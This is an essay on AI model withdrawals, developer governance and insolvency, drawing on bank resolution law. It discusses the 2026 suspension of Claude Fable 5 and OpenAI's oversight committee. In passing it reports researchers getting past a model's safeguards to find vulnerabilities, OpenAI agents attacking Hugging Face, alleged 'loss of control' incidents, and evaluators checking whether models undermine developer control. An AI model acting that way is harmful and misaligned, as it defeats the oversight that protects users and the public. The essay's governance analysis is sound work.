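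The FSB followed this in 2016 with separate guidance on operational continuity, which covers contracts, governance, staffing, information systems and financial resources (FindKnowDo, *FSB Issues Guidance on Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Banks*). A bank needs money as well as contracts, because even a contract written to survive its failure protects it only while it keeps paying, as the consultancy FedFin noted. In 2024 the FSB added a note because banks had come to rely more on outside digital suppliers (FIN, *FSB adds to guidance on operational continuity*, 2024).

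A developer that wants to withdraw a model gradually needs computing capacity, working safety filters and staff to monitor them until the last customer leaves. If running an old model costs $2 million a week, nine weeks' notice costs $18 million. The developer also can't use the chips running the old model for newer ones, which may be the larger loss when computing power is scarce.

### OpenAI's two retirements of GPT-4o

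When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that GPT-5 would replace the older models as soon as each user had access to it, so users had no time to prepare. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog that businesses using the older models through OpenAI's API, which lets other software call a model, kept their access.

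Users protested, and on 8 August Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for some paying subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again by default, and he had promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. He called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on for work, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, and remarked on how attached some users had become to particular models.

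The second retirement was more gradual. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. According to OpenAI's help pages, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks) until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement. API access again stayed unchanged for the time being.

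OpenAI justified the retirement partly on the grounds that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This figure probably understates demand if the total includes free users, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying ones. A small share can also be a lot of people, since 0.1% of 100 million daily users would be 100,000.

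GPT-4o in ChatGPT would still not count as a critical function under the FSB's test. Most users could switch to another model in seconds, and a writer who disliked the new model's style lost fairly little. The test works less well for users who had grown attached to GPT-4o, because for them another model may be no substitute at all. Bank regulators can set aside serious harm to a few customers because their task is to protect the financial system. A supervisor of AI developers would have less reason to do so, and might require longer notice before the withdrawal of products that people use as companions.

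### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It gave customers no advance notice and told them in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

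Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, an "is informed" letter, which is a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export regulation that covers items foreign military intelligence might obtain.

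Commerce was using both powers in a new way. The law firm points out that the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The military-intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners everywhere. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises the related problem that the letter restricted the models without specifying any controlled items they might help someone produce.

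The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. S&P Global reported that Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told members of Congress that the decision rested on a risk evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". Anthropic considered the findings minor and said the letter had not explained the government's concern in any detail.

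On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, writing that work with the government had yielded "significant progress", Fortune (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. DW reported that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity, and that Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls.

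Customers moved to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to Anthropic's earlier Opus models, which The Next Web called a significant downgrade for programming. The consultancy Gartner advised companies to choose a replacement for each task instead of accepting Anthropic's automatic fallback, and to halt any task for which lower quality was unacceptable. The UK AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models.

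Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the government. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion's complaint claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and described the model as integral to its platform. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit therefore did not settle whether the order was lawful.

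Legion's claim is hard to reconcile with the dates. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and the older models that Legion could have used the week before were still available. Legion also feared falling behind its competitors, but they had lost Fable 5 too. Because the order came so early, it probably did less damage to most customers, who still had their previous arrangements. A year later, the same order could have affected products that no longer worked with any other model.

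### What Anthropic could have prepared

Anthropic could have prepared for a sudden order to restrict access, even though it could not have planned for this particular one. It had to disable the models for everyone because it could not separate groups of users. Citigroup had a comparable problem in 2023, when it could not model its derivatives counterparty by counterparty. If Anthropic had already verified the staff of some important customers, it might have been able to keep serving them.

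The order also cut off Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people the company needed to repair the safeguards. Two weeks later, Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted the foreign employees for Mythos 5. Banks list their essential staff so that they can find this kind of dependence beforehand.

As a third preparation, a developer could build and test a restricted mode in advance and offer it to officials as an alternative to full withdrawal. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so a user loses the stronger model's answer to that request but keeps the rest of the service. A restricted mode would be much stricter and might, for example, refuse all cybersecurity work. It would preserve most customers' uses of the model while removing the dangerous ones, much as a resolution preserves a bank's critical functions. Officials might refuse the offer if they did not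 trust the filter, so an outside body would need to test it first.

A developer could also prepare better if it knew what would trigger an order and what would end it. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written by a former White House official who was about to join OpenAI, argues that the government had created a licensing system without publishing its requirements, and perhaps without knowing what they were. OpenAI had an interest in clearer rules, but so did Anthropic's customers, who could not tell whether to wait a week or rebuild their products.

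### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A customer can also stop using a model that the developer is willing to keep supplying. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued, and the two sides were in litigation in Washington and California in June 2026, The Next Web reported.

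In such a dispute, military users and contractors that rely on Claude have to find a replacement themselves. Anthropic can keep the service running, but that does not help a unit whose superiors have told it to stop using it. Commercially available rivals may not be usable substitutes, because they would probably need security approval before they could handle classified work. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, kept using Mythos, according to the same report. It may have had no equally good alternative for finding software vulnerabilities.

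### The test applied to a hospital group

In a hypothetical group of ten hospitals, 3,000 doctors use an AI service to draft notes from their consultations. The service runs on one developer's model and saves each doctor 40 minutes in an eight-hour day. If the model disappears overnight, the doctors have to type their own notes, and the group loses 2,000 hours of their time each day, equivalent to the working days of 250 doctors.

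The withdrawal would affect patients at different times. Appointments would run late on the first day, and within a few weeks the group would have to cancel clinics or accept less detailed notes. But if the service also drafts the medication list each patient takes home, a missing or hurried list could harm someone that first afternoon. The group should plan for the lists separately, much as bank planners treat current accounts differently from long-term loans.

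How quickly the hospitals could switch depends partly on testing. A model that has never drafted their notes might leave out an allergy or confuse two drugs, so the group has to test it first.

| Replacement | Working days to switch | Doctors' hours lost if there is no notice |
|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same developer, already tested | 2 | 4,000 |
| Rival model, already tested | 5 | 10,000 |
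| Rival model, not yet tested | 40 | 80,000 |

The group could switch even to the untested rival without losing any time if it had 64 days' notice (about 45 working days), as some of OpenAI's customers did in 2026. With 15 days' notice, it would lose about 58,000 hours.

Keeping a tested rival ready costs money, and the FSB recognises that customers may find it too expensive to prepare for an unlikely failure. If the testing costs $300,000 a year and an hour of a doctor's time is worth $100, the tested rival saves $7 million in one sudden withdrawal. The testing is worth paying for if the group expects such a withdrawal more often than about once every 23 years. The group would have to repeat the tests whenever either model changed, which can happen often. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after retiring GPT-4o.

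The last step is to consider the developer's market share. Ten hospitals are few customers, so under the FSB's test, drafting their notes would generally not be a critical function of the developer, however much the hospitals depended on it. It probably would be if the same model drafted notes in 60% of a country's hospitals. Rivals might not have enough computing capacity to take on all those hospitals at once, and their support staff would be overwhelmed.

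There may be no single company that knows how large that share is. A hospital knows which service it bought, and the service's maker knows which model it uses. But the model's developer may see only the account of a software company or cloud provider, and not that hospitals use the model through it. A supervisor would have to collect this information from customers and suppliers before a withdrawal, because collecting it would take longer than an evening.

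### When the backup fails too

The hospital group has contracts with two developers, but the second contract protects it only against problems that the two developers do not share. Suppose each model is unavailable 2% of the time, or about a week a year. If the causes are unrelated, both models will be down together for about three and a half hours a year. But if both run in the same cloud provider's data centres, and the provider causes half of each model's downtime, they will be down together for more than three and a half days a year.

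Relying on a cloud provider can also delay a model's return. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, but customers who used it through outside cloud platforms had to wait longer, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

Two models can share a weakness even when they run on separate computers. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code that exploited one of those vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted to show that the order was unjustified. But if the results were accurate, customers had replacements in June only because the government restricted two of Anthropic's models and no others. If it had applied the same standard to every developer, it would have removed the replacements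 too.

On 26 June, another developer limited its newest models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. Hyperdimensional identified the model as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Customers could still use GPT-5.5, but the obvious substitute for a frontier model was unavailable for a related reason.

The FSB tells authorities to consider this possibility for banks by asking whether the main providers are so similar that trouble at one would probably mean trouble at the others, and whether a replacement that works when one bank fails would also work in a general crisis. The hospital group should keep at least one fallback that does not depend on a large language model, such as typed templates, and practise using it. The fallback would be slower than any of the AI replacements, but it would still work if the models shared a flaw or a government issued an order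 against frontier models.

### Duties for customers and suppliers

Financial firms already have to plan for losing an important technology supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires them to keep tested exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions. Contracts for these services must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves to a replacement. The Act also puts the suppliers that matter most to European finance under direct oversight.

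In the United Kingdom, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The financial regulators' rules then require the supplier to map the people, technology and other suppliers behind its important services, test how it would cope with disruption, and prepare for those services to end.

If a developer retired an AI model for commercial reasons, these duties would help a bank that used the model to screen payments for fraud. They would help less in a case like Fable 5, because a developer cannot disobey an export order to honour a transition period. The bank's own tested exit plan would still be useful.

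Both regimes exist to protect finance, so the hospital group would gain little from either. A developer that supplies thousands of hospitals but few financial firms would be unlikely to meet the test for designation. A wider regime could designate suppliers based on the potential harm to the public, whichever industry they serve.

### Keeping a withdrawn model

OpenAI was able to bring GPT-4o back within days in 2025 partly because it was still running the model for API customers. Anthropic had kept Fable 5 intact and restored it a day after the controls ended. If either company had deleted the weights, its users would have had to accept a successor, even if the withdrawal turned out to be a mistake.

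Storing weights is cheap compared with running a model, but to bring a stored model back into use, the developer also needs suitable chips, software that can still run the model and safety filters updated for the latest attacks. Fable 5 returned with a new filter after only 19 days, and a model stored for three years would probably need much more work.

A developer could therefore make customers two promises, one about how long it will keep running a model after announcing its retirement and one about how quickly it could restart the model afterwards. The hospital group might need the second promise if it discovered, a month after switching, that the new model was leaving allergies out of patients' notes. If a model was withdrawn because it was dangerous, the developer would have to protect the stored weights as carefully as when the model was in use, since a thief could run the model without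 its safeguards.

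## Who may order a pause or a wind-down

The US Commerce Secretary took Claude Fable 5 off the market with one letter. Putting a large US banking group into resolution under Title II requires more than one official, because bank law divides the decision between the company and several public bodies and sets the order in which they act. Frontier developers have published much less about who can stop them, and most of the people named in their documents work for the developer or sit on its board.

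### Why bank boards wait too long

A bank's board decides whether to take recovery measures, and the board of a US parent company decides whether to file for bankruptcy. In the European Union, directors who believe their bank is failing or likely to fail must tell the supervisor. The supervisor can replace senior managers or appoint a temporary administrator before the bank reaches that point.

Boards tend to file for bankruptcy late because shareholders usually lose everything when they do. Suppose a group files today, its creditors are repaid in full and its shareholders get nothing. If the board instead waits six months, the group has a one-in-five chance of recovering, which would make its shares worth $10 billion, and a four-in-five chance of failing, which would lose creditors $5 billion. On average, waiting gains the shareholders $2 billion and costs the creditors $4 billion. The directors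 also expect to lose their jobs if they file, and they can usually find some reason to hope that results will improve.

The governance triggers in US resolution plans are meant to counter this delay. Many of the largest banks have added secured support agreements, contracts that oblige the parent to send money to its subsidiaries once its own resources fall to a set level. Directors cannot withhold the money to save the parent, but a bankruptcy filing still requires their vote.

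If they refuse, officials can turn to Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act. Directors who agree in good faith to an FDIC receivership are not liable to shareholders or creditors for doing so, which gives them one less reason to resist.

### The three keys of Title II

Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, described Title II as a "three keys process", according to Dodd Frank Update. For most large banking groups, the Federal Reserve Board, the FDIC's board and the Treasury Secretary each hold a key.

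At least two-thirds of the members of each of two boards, the Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC board, must vote to recommend a receivership, according to PolicyRisk's guide to the statute, *§5383 Systemic Risk Determination*. When every seat is filled, that means five of the Fed's seven members and four of the FDIC's five, so three Fed members or two FDIC members can block the recommendation. If the company is a securities broker or dealer, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes instead of the FDIC. The Treasury Secretary then decides in consultation with the President (U.S. Treasury, 2018, review of Title II).

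If the company's directors object, the Secretary must petition a federal court in Washington. The court has 24 hours to rule and can consider only whether the Secretary had a reasonable basis for finding that the company is a financial company and is in default or close to it. If the court does not rule in time, the receivership goes ahead.

This procedure protects a company from one official's bad judgement, but it also lets any of the three key holders prevent a receivership by doing nothing.

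### The European sequence

In the EU's banking union, the European Central Bank normally decides whether a large bank is failing or likely to fail, after consulting the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the resolution authority for these banks. According to the SRB's *Resolution process* (2026), the SRB then checks that private measures and supervisory action cannot prevent the failure, and assesses whether a resolution would be in the public interest. If it would, the SRB adopts a resolution scheme, which specifies the tools to use and any money to draw from a bank-financed fund. Otherwise, the bank is wound up under national law.

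EU institutions then have at most 24 hours to approve the scheme, according to the Council of the EU's *How the Single Resolution Mechanism works*, last reviewed in February 2025. If the European Commission objects to details within the SRB's discretion, the SRB has eight hours to change them. The Commission has 12 hours to object to the public interest finding or the use of the fund. If it does, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, has another 12 hours to decide by simple majority. National authorities carry out the approved scheme.

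A resolution scheme takes effect unless someone objects in time, so an institution cannot block it by staying silent out of hesitation. This is a better default than the American one for a bank that has to reopen on Monday. The procedure has also worked. The European Central Bank declared Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, to be failing on the evening of 6 June 2017, and by the next morning the authorities had sold it to Santander for €1.

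### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's arrangements are unusually well documented because California and Delaware insisted on them. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by its original nonprofit. The two states' attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a set of undertakings.

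Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot join that board. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists matching commitments.

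A release decision can therefore pass through three levels at OpenAI. The internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and the committee can overrule them. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, cited this testimony as encouraging. The testimony is good evidence that the committee has real power, though the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why.

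The committee's power over training and testing, where the 2026 incidents happened, is less clear. The agreement with California mentions halting releases but not halting a training run. The committee's approval right may cover training and testing, since it extends to safety processes in "model development", but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines that right.

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later. The Not For Private Gain coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. It also found no public evidence that the committee's members, who are part-time directors, have dedicated staff. A part-time committee without its own staff depends on the company's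 employees to tell it when something needs to be stopped.

OpenAI has since added expertise to the committee. On 9 September, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the committee and the nonprofit's board (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). If he stays off the company's board, he would also fulfil the nonprofit's promise to Delaware to have, by late October, a second director who is not on the company's board.

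OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn may have made employees less willing to raise concerns. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the committee and two other oversight bodies, that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in the dispute, which apparently concerned how they shared information with an outside safety group. But the committee needs to know whether they are right, because it cannot overrule a decision that nobody reports to it.

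In May 2026 OpenAI added a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaching the new framework, but Not For Private Gain points out that it omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level without adequate safeguards. An outsider can therefore enforce the new framework's promises more easily than the stronger ones in the Preparedness Framework.

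### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer jointly decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether to go ahead with training or release. If they decided to proceed, they had to share the decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting. The scaling officer is a senior insider; Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took the post in 2024.

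The Trust's main power is to choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can use this power to influence Anthropic's direction over months, but it is a slow way to halt a training run that must stop the same day. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

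Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework relied on internal councils to review the response when a model approached a dangerous capability level. None of the councils is independent of Google. The executives and board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rank above them. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of its shareholder votes.

| Decision | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
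|---|---|---|---|
| US bank's bankruptcy filing | Managers | The parent's board | Officials, by using Title II |
| Title II receivership | Federal Reserve and FDIC boards | Treasury Secretary, consulting the President | A federal court, on narrow grounds |
| EU resolution | European Central Bank finds the bank is failing | Single Resolution Board | Commission and, on some points, the Council |
| OpenAI model release | Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | Safety and Security Committee |
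| Anthropic model release (2025 policy) | Staff who assess the model | Chief executive and scaling officer | The board |
| Google DeepMind model release | Safety staff and internal councils | Senior executives | Alphabet's leadership |

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's experience shows that formal authority can have little practical effect. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of its nonprofit voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do so because the nonprofit controlled the business and the investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

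The decision lasted five days. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also had money at stake in a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board appointed two interim chief executives in succession before agreeing late on 21 November to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

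The directors had prepared badly, giving staff and investors almost no explanation and failing to secure a successor whom employees would accept. Swiss officials preparing to resolve Credit Suisse, by contrast, had identified a new chair and obtained foreign authorities' support. Bank employees can resign too, but a resolution authority can keep the business running under new management, and no rival was offering to hire nearly all of Credit Suisse's staff at once.

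The crisis over the chief executive's dismissal is only a partial guide to how a safety pause would go. An outside law firm later found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, and many employees might accept a delayed release more readily than the loss of their chief executive. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a 2026 petition on slowing the frontier. The two delays Kolter described apparently did the company little harm, and nobody has tested whether his committee could maintain a six-month halt that threatened a share sale or a large customer's contract.

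### What governments can order

The European Commission has the most direct legal power over a model already on the market. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require a developer to restrict access to a general-purpose model, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

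The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so it has little or no enforcement record. A recall would also work poorly for a model whose weights anyone can download. The power applies to the EU market, so it would not let the Commission halt a training run in California or stop a company there from using an unreleased model internally, as OpenAI was doing in July.

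No US federal body has a general power to order a developer to pause training. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 by adapting export rules written for other purposes. The Federal Trade Commission can ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive practices, which might cover a broken safety promise but not a dangerous model as such. OpenAI and other developers have accepted independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but that agreement is voluntary.

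The California attorney general can protect OpenAI's committee but cannot order a pause himself. OpenAI must notify him before any material change to the committee's authority, and give him 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control. He can take disputes over the agreement to a San Francisco court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A judge could order a company to change its conduct, but a contested lawsuit usually takes far longer than training a model.

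### Embedded evaluators

After the September pledges of employee-like access for outside evaluators, OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November 2026, with four organisations.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
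| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks, with a longer study intended for 2027 |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These evaluators should learn much more than outsiders who test a finished product, but they have less access than employees. Apollo's staff can examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He considers the agreements worthwhile but short of what Altman promised.

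OpenAI can also remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo negotiated a useful protection against this, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). This lets readers know that evidence is missing, even if they cannot see it.

None of the published terms lets an evaluator halt training or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight. OpenAI could give them weight by agreeing that serious findings go directly to its Safety and Security Committee, which already has the power to act on them.

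### A test for claims of authority

*Who Can Say No?*, the October 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues, sets out a way to tell real authority from a reassuring description of it. They ask who inside a company can stop a dangerous system, what an outsider can do when they disagree, and what happens when companies build AI faster than anyone can check it. A good answer has four parts:

- an identifiable person who owns the decision, not a committee or a job title
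- the date when the arrangement took effect or will do so
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used or has tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened

Under the proposal, companies would publish their answers first, because a company can do that without its competitors' agreement. Contracts, and later laws, would give an outside supervisor the power to stop specific actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a test environment. An independent body would pay the supervisor from a fund that all the developers contribute to.

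Rosenbacke and colleagues base their proposed contract on bank supervision, and argue that Anthropic's plan for evaluators lacks three of its features. A bank supervisor does not depend on the bank's goodwill for its pay, can escalate from a question to an order, and can ultimately act against the bank. The researchers expect developers to resist being bound alone, so the contract would take effect only once enough developers had signed it. Three of the researchers build tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted the idea.

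The table applies their test to FINMA's power to put Credit Suisse into resolution and to the OpenAI committee's power to stop a model.

| Part of the answer | Credit Suisse and FINMA | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Person | FINMA's board decided collectively, under its chair, Marlene Amstad | Zico Kolter chairs the committee; OpenAI has not said who ordered the summer pauses |
| Date | Restructuring powers in force since 2011 | Committee's authority set out in September 2024 and confirmed in October 2025 |
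| Number | 382 points for the bank to fix, 2018 to 2022 | Two formal requests for delay |
| Stop | Rehearsed in part in November 2022, never used | Used on releases; no known use on training |

Neither Credit Suisse nor OpenAI passes completely. FINMA recorded hundreds of faults at Credit Suisse, but that number does not show how often the bank changed a decision because of them. OpenAI fails on training and internal testing but does surprisingly well on releases, although the information came out through a lawsuit and not because the company published it.

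One weakness of the test is that it counts a small stop as much as a large one. A committee that twice delayed a minor model by a week would pass the fourth part, while an authority that was fully ready to resolve a global bank but had never needed to would have no stop to report. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a count of stops is not a score, and consider the number of decisions that a challenge changed more informative.

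A rehearsal would better indicate whether OpenAI could stop a training run. An evaluator could report an invented but serious finding on a Friday evening, and observers could record how long it took to reach Kolter, whether he could order a halt, and whether staff carried it out.

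## If an AI developer became insolvent

A frontier developer that ran out of money would go through ordinary US bankruptcy. The FDIC could not take it over, because Title II covers only financial companies. A judge would oversee the case, and whoever ran the company would have to get as much as possible for its creditors. Bankruptcy law does not make anyone specifically responsible for keeping a dangerous model away from people who might misuse it.

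### What the company owns

Large companies usually file under Chapter 11, which leaves the managers in charge while they reorganise or sell the business. Under Chapter 7, a trustee replaces the managers and sells everything. Either filing creates an estate, which holds almost everything the company owns or has a right to.

Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) notes that an AI company's systems can combine its own code and data with parts it licenses or rents. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues explain in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* that bankruptcy gives the company no new rights to those parts. A developer that trained its own model probably owns the weights, but some data licences restrict commercial use of anything built from the data. Chafetz and colleagues note that courts have not yet decided how such terms apply to AI training. They deliberately exclude companies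 that both build and run their own models, such as frontier developers.

Trade secret law probably offers the best legal protection for a model's weights, and that protection depends on keeping them secret. Creditors therefore have a reason to pay to keep the weights secure, but only while they expect someone to buy the model.

The filing also triggers an automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits and debt collection. A lender with a claim on the weights could not seize them without the judge's permission. Governments can generally keep enforcing safety laws during a stay, but they cannot collect money. A case like California's against OpenAI could therefore probably continue in part. The stay does not prevent theft or keep employees from resigning.

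### Contracts the company can drop

A bankrupt company can keep the contracts it wants and reject the others. The other party to a rejected contract can claim damages but usually recovers only part of them.

Suppose a developer has agreed to pay $3 billion a month for computing capacity for another two years, or $72 billion in total. It rejects the contract, and the supplier rents the same chips to someone else for $2 billion a month. The supplier then has a claim for the remaining $24 billion. If creditors like it receive 25 cents on the dollar, the supplier gets $6 billion. The developer avoids most of the cost but loses the chips. If those chips were running the model for customers, the customers lose access, so a manager's decision about which contracts to reject also affects which services survive.

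The developer might also lose contracts it wants to keep. Courts have held that a company may need the owner's consent to transfer a non-exclusive licence for intellectual property. According to Morgan Lewis, some US federal circuits, including those covering Delaware and California, also bar a company in bankruptcy from keeping a licence it could not transfer, even if it has no plan to transfer it. Anthropic is a Delaware company based in San Francisco, so a single licensor might be able to hold up its reorganisation.

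### Selling the weights

Under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, a judge can approve a sale that gives the buyer the assets free of earlier debts and claims. This makes bankruptcy sales fast and attractive to buyers.

Chafetz and colleagues mention the 2025 bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company, in connection with the main safeguard for sensitive assets, the privacy ombudsman. The court can appoint one to advise on a proposed sale of personal information that the company's privacy policy does not allow. The ombudsman can compare the sale with what the company promised its customers. A buyer can agree to honour the same promises, and customers can ask the buyer to delete their records.

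An ombudsman might also examine the sale of an AI developer's stored conversations, or of a model trained on medical records. But the ombudsman's job is to protect the people whose information is for sale. The people at risk from a dangerous model may never have dealt with the developer, and the developer has made them no promise that a court could check the sale against.

Genetic records and model weights can both be copied, so a seller might keep a copy or sell several. With weights, the duty to creditors could encourage this. Suppose one buyer offers $5 billion for the only copy of a model, and ten others each offer $800 million for a non-exclusive copy. The ten sales would raise $8 billion, which is $3 billion more for creditors, so a manager would need a legal reason to refuse them. But if the sales went ahead, the public would depend on ten companies to keep the model secure instead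 of one.

The US government can review a foreign buyer on national security grounds and could restrict exports of the weights. An American buyer with poor security might face no such review. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might help a little. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, states that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. It is unclear how much a bankruptcy judge would let that purpose reduce what creditors receive.

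A lender could also acquire the weights without an auction. Companies in Chapter 11 often need new loans to keep operating, and lenders commonly ask for a claim on nearly all of the company's assets. If the developer defaulted on such a loan, a lender with no experience of AI security could end up with the weights.

Old weights might have no buyer. A trustee can normally abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. The US Supreme Court limited this power in 1986, in a case about toxic waste oil where the trustee had ended security measures at the sites holding the oil. It held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of laws that protect public health or safety from identified hazards. The same principle could apply to dangerous weights, but it is unclear whether any current AI law is specific enough.

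### Customers and security staff

Continued service to customers is probably easier to fund than developers' losses suggest. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion from them. Most of its computing costs came from research and training. The longest notice OpenAI gave GPT-4o customers was 64 days. At Anthropic's rates, serving customers for that long would cost about $840 million and bring in nearly $5.8 billion. A developer that stopped training could therefore run its models profitably for a while, provided it kept enough chips and customers.

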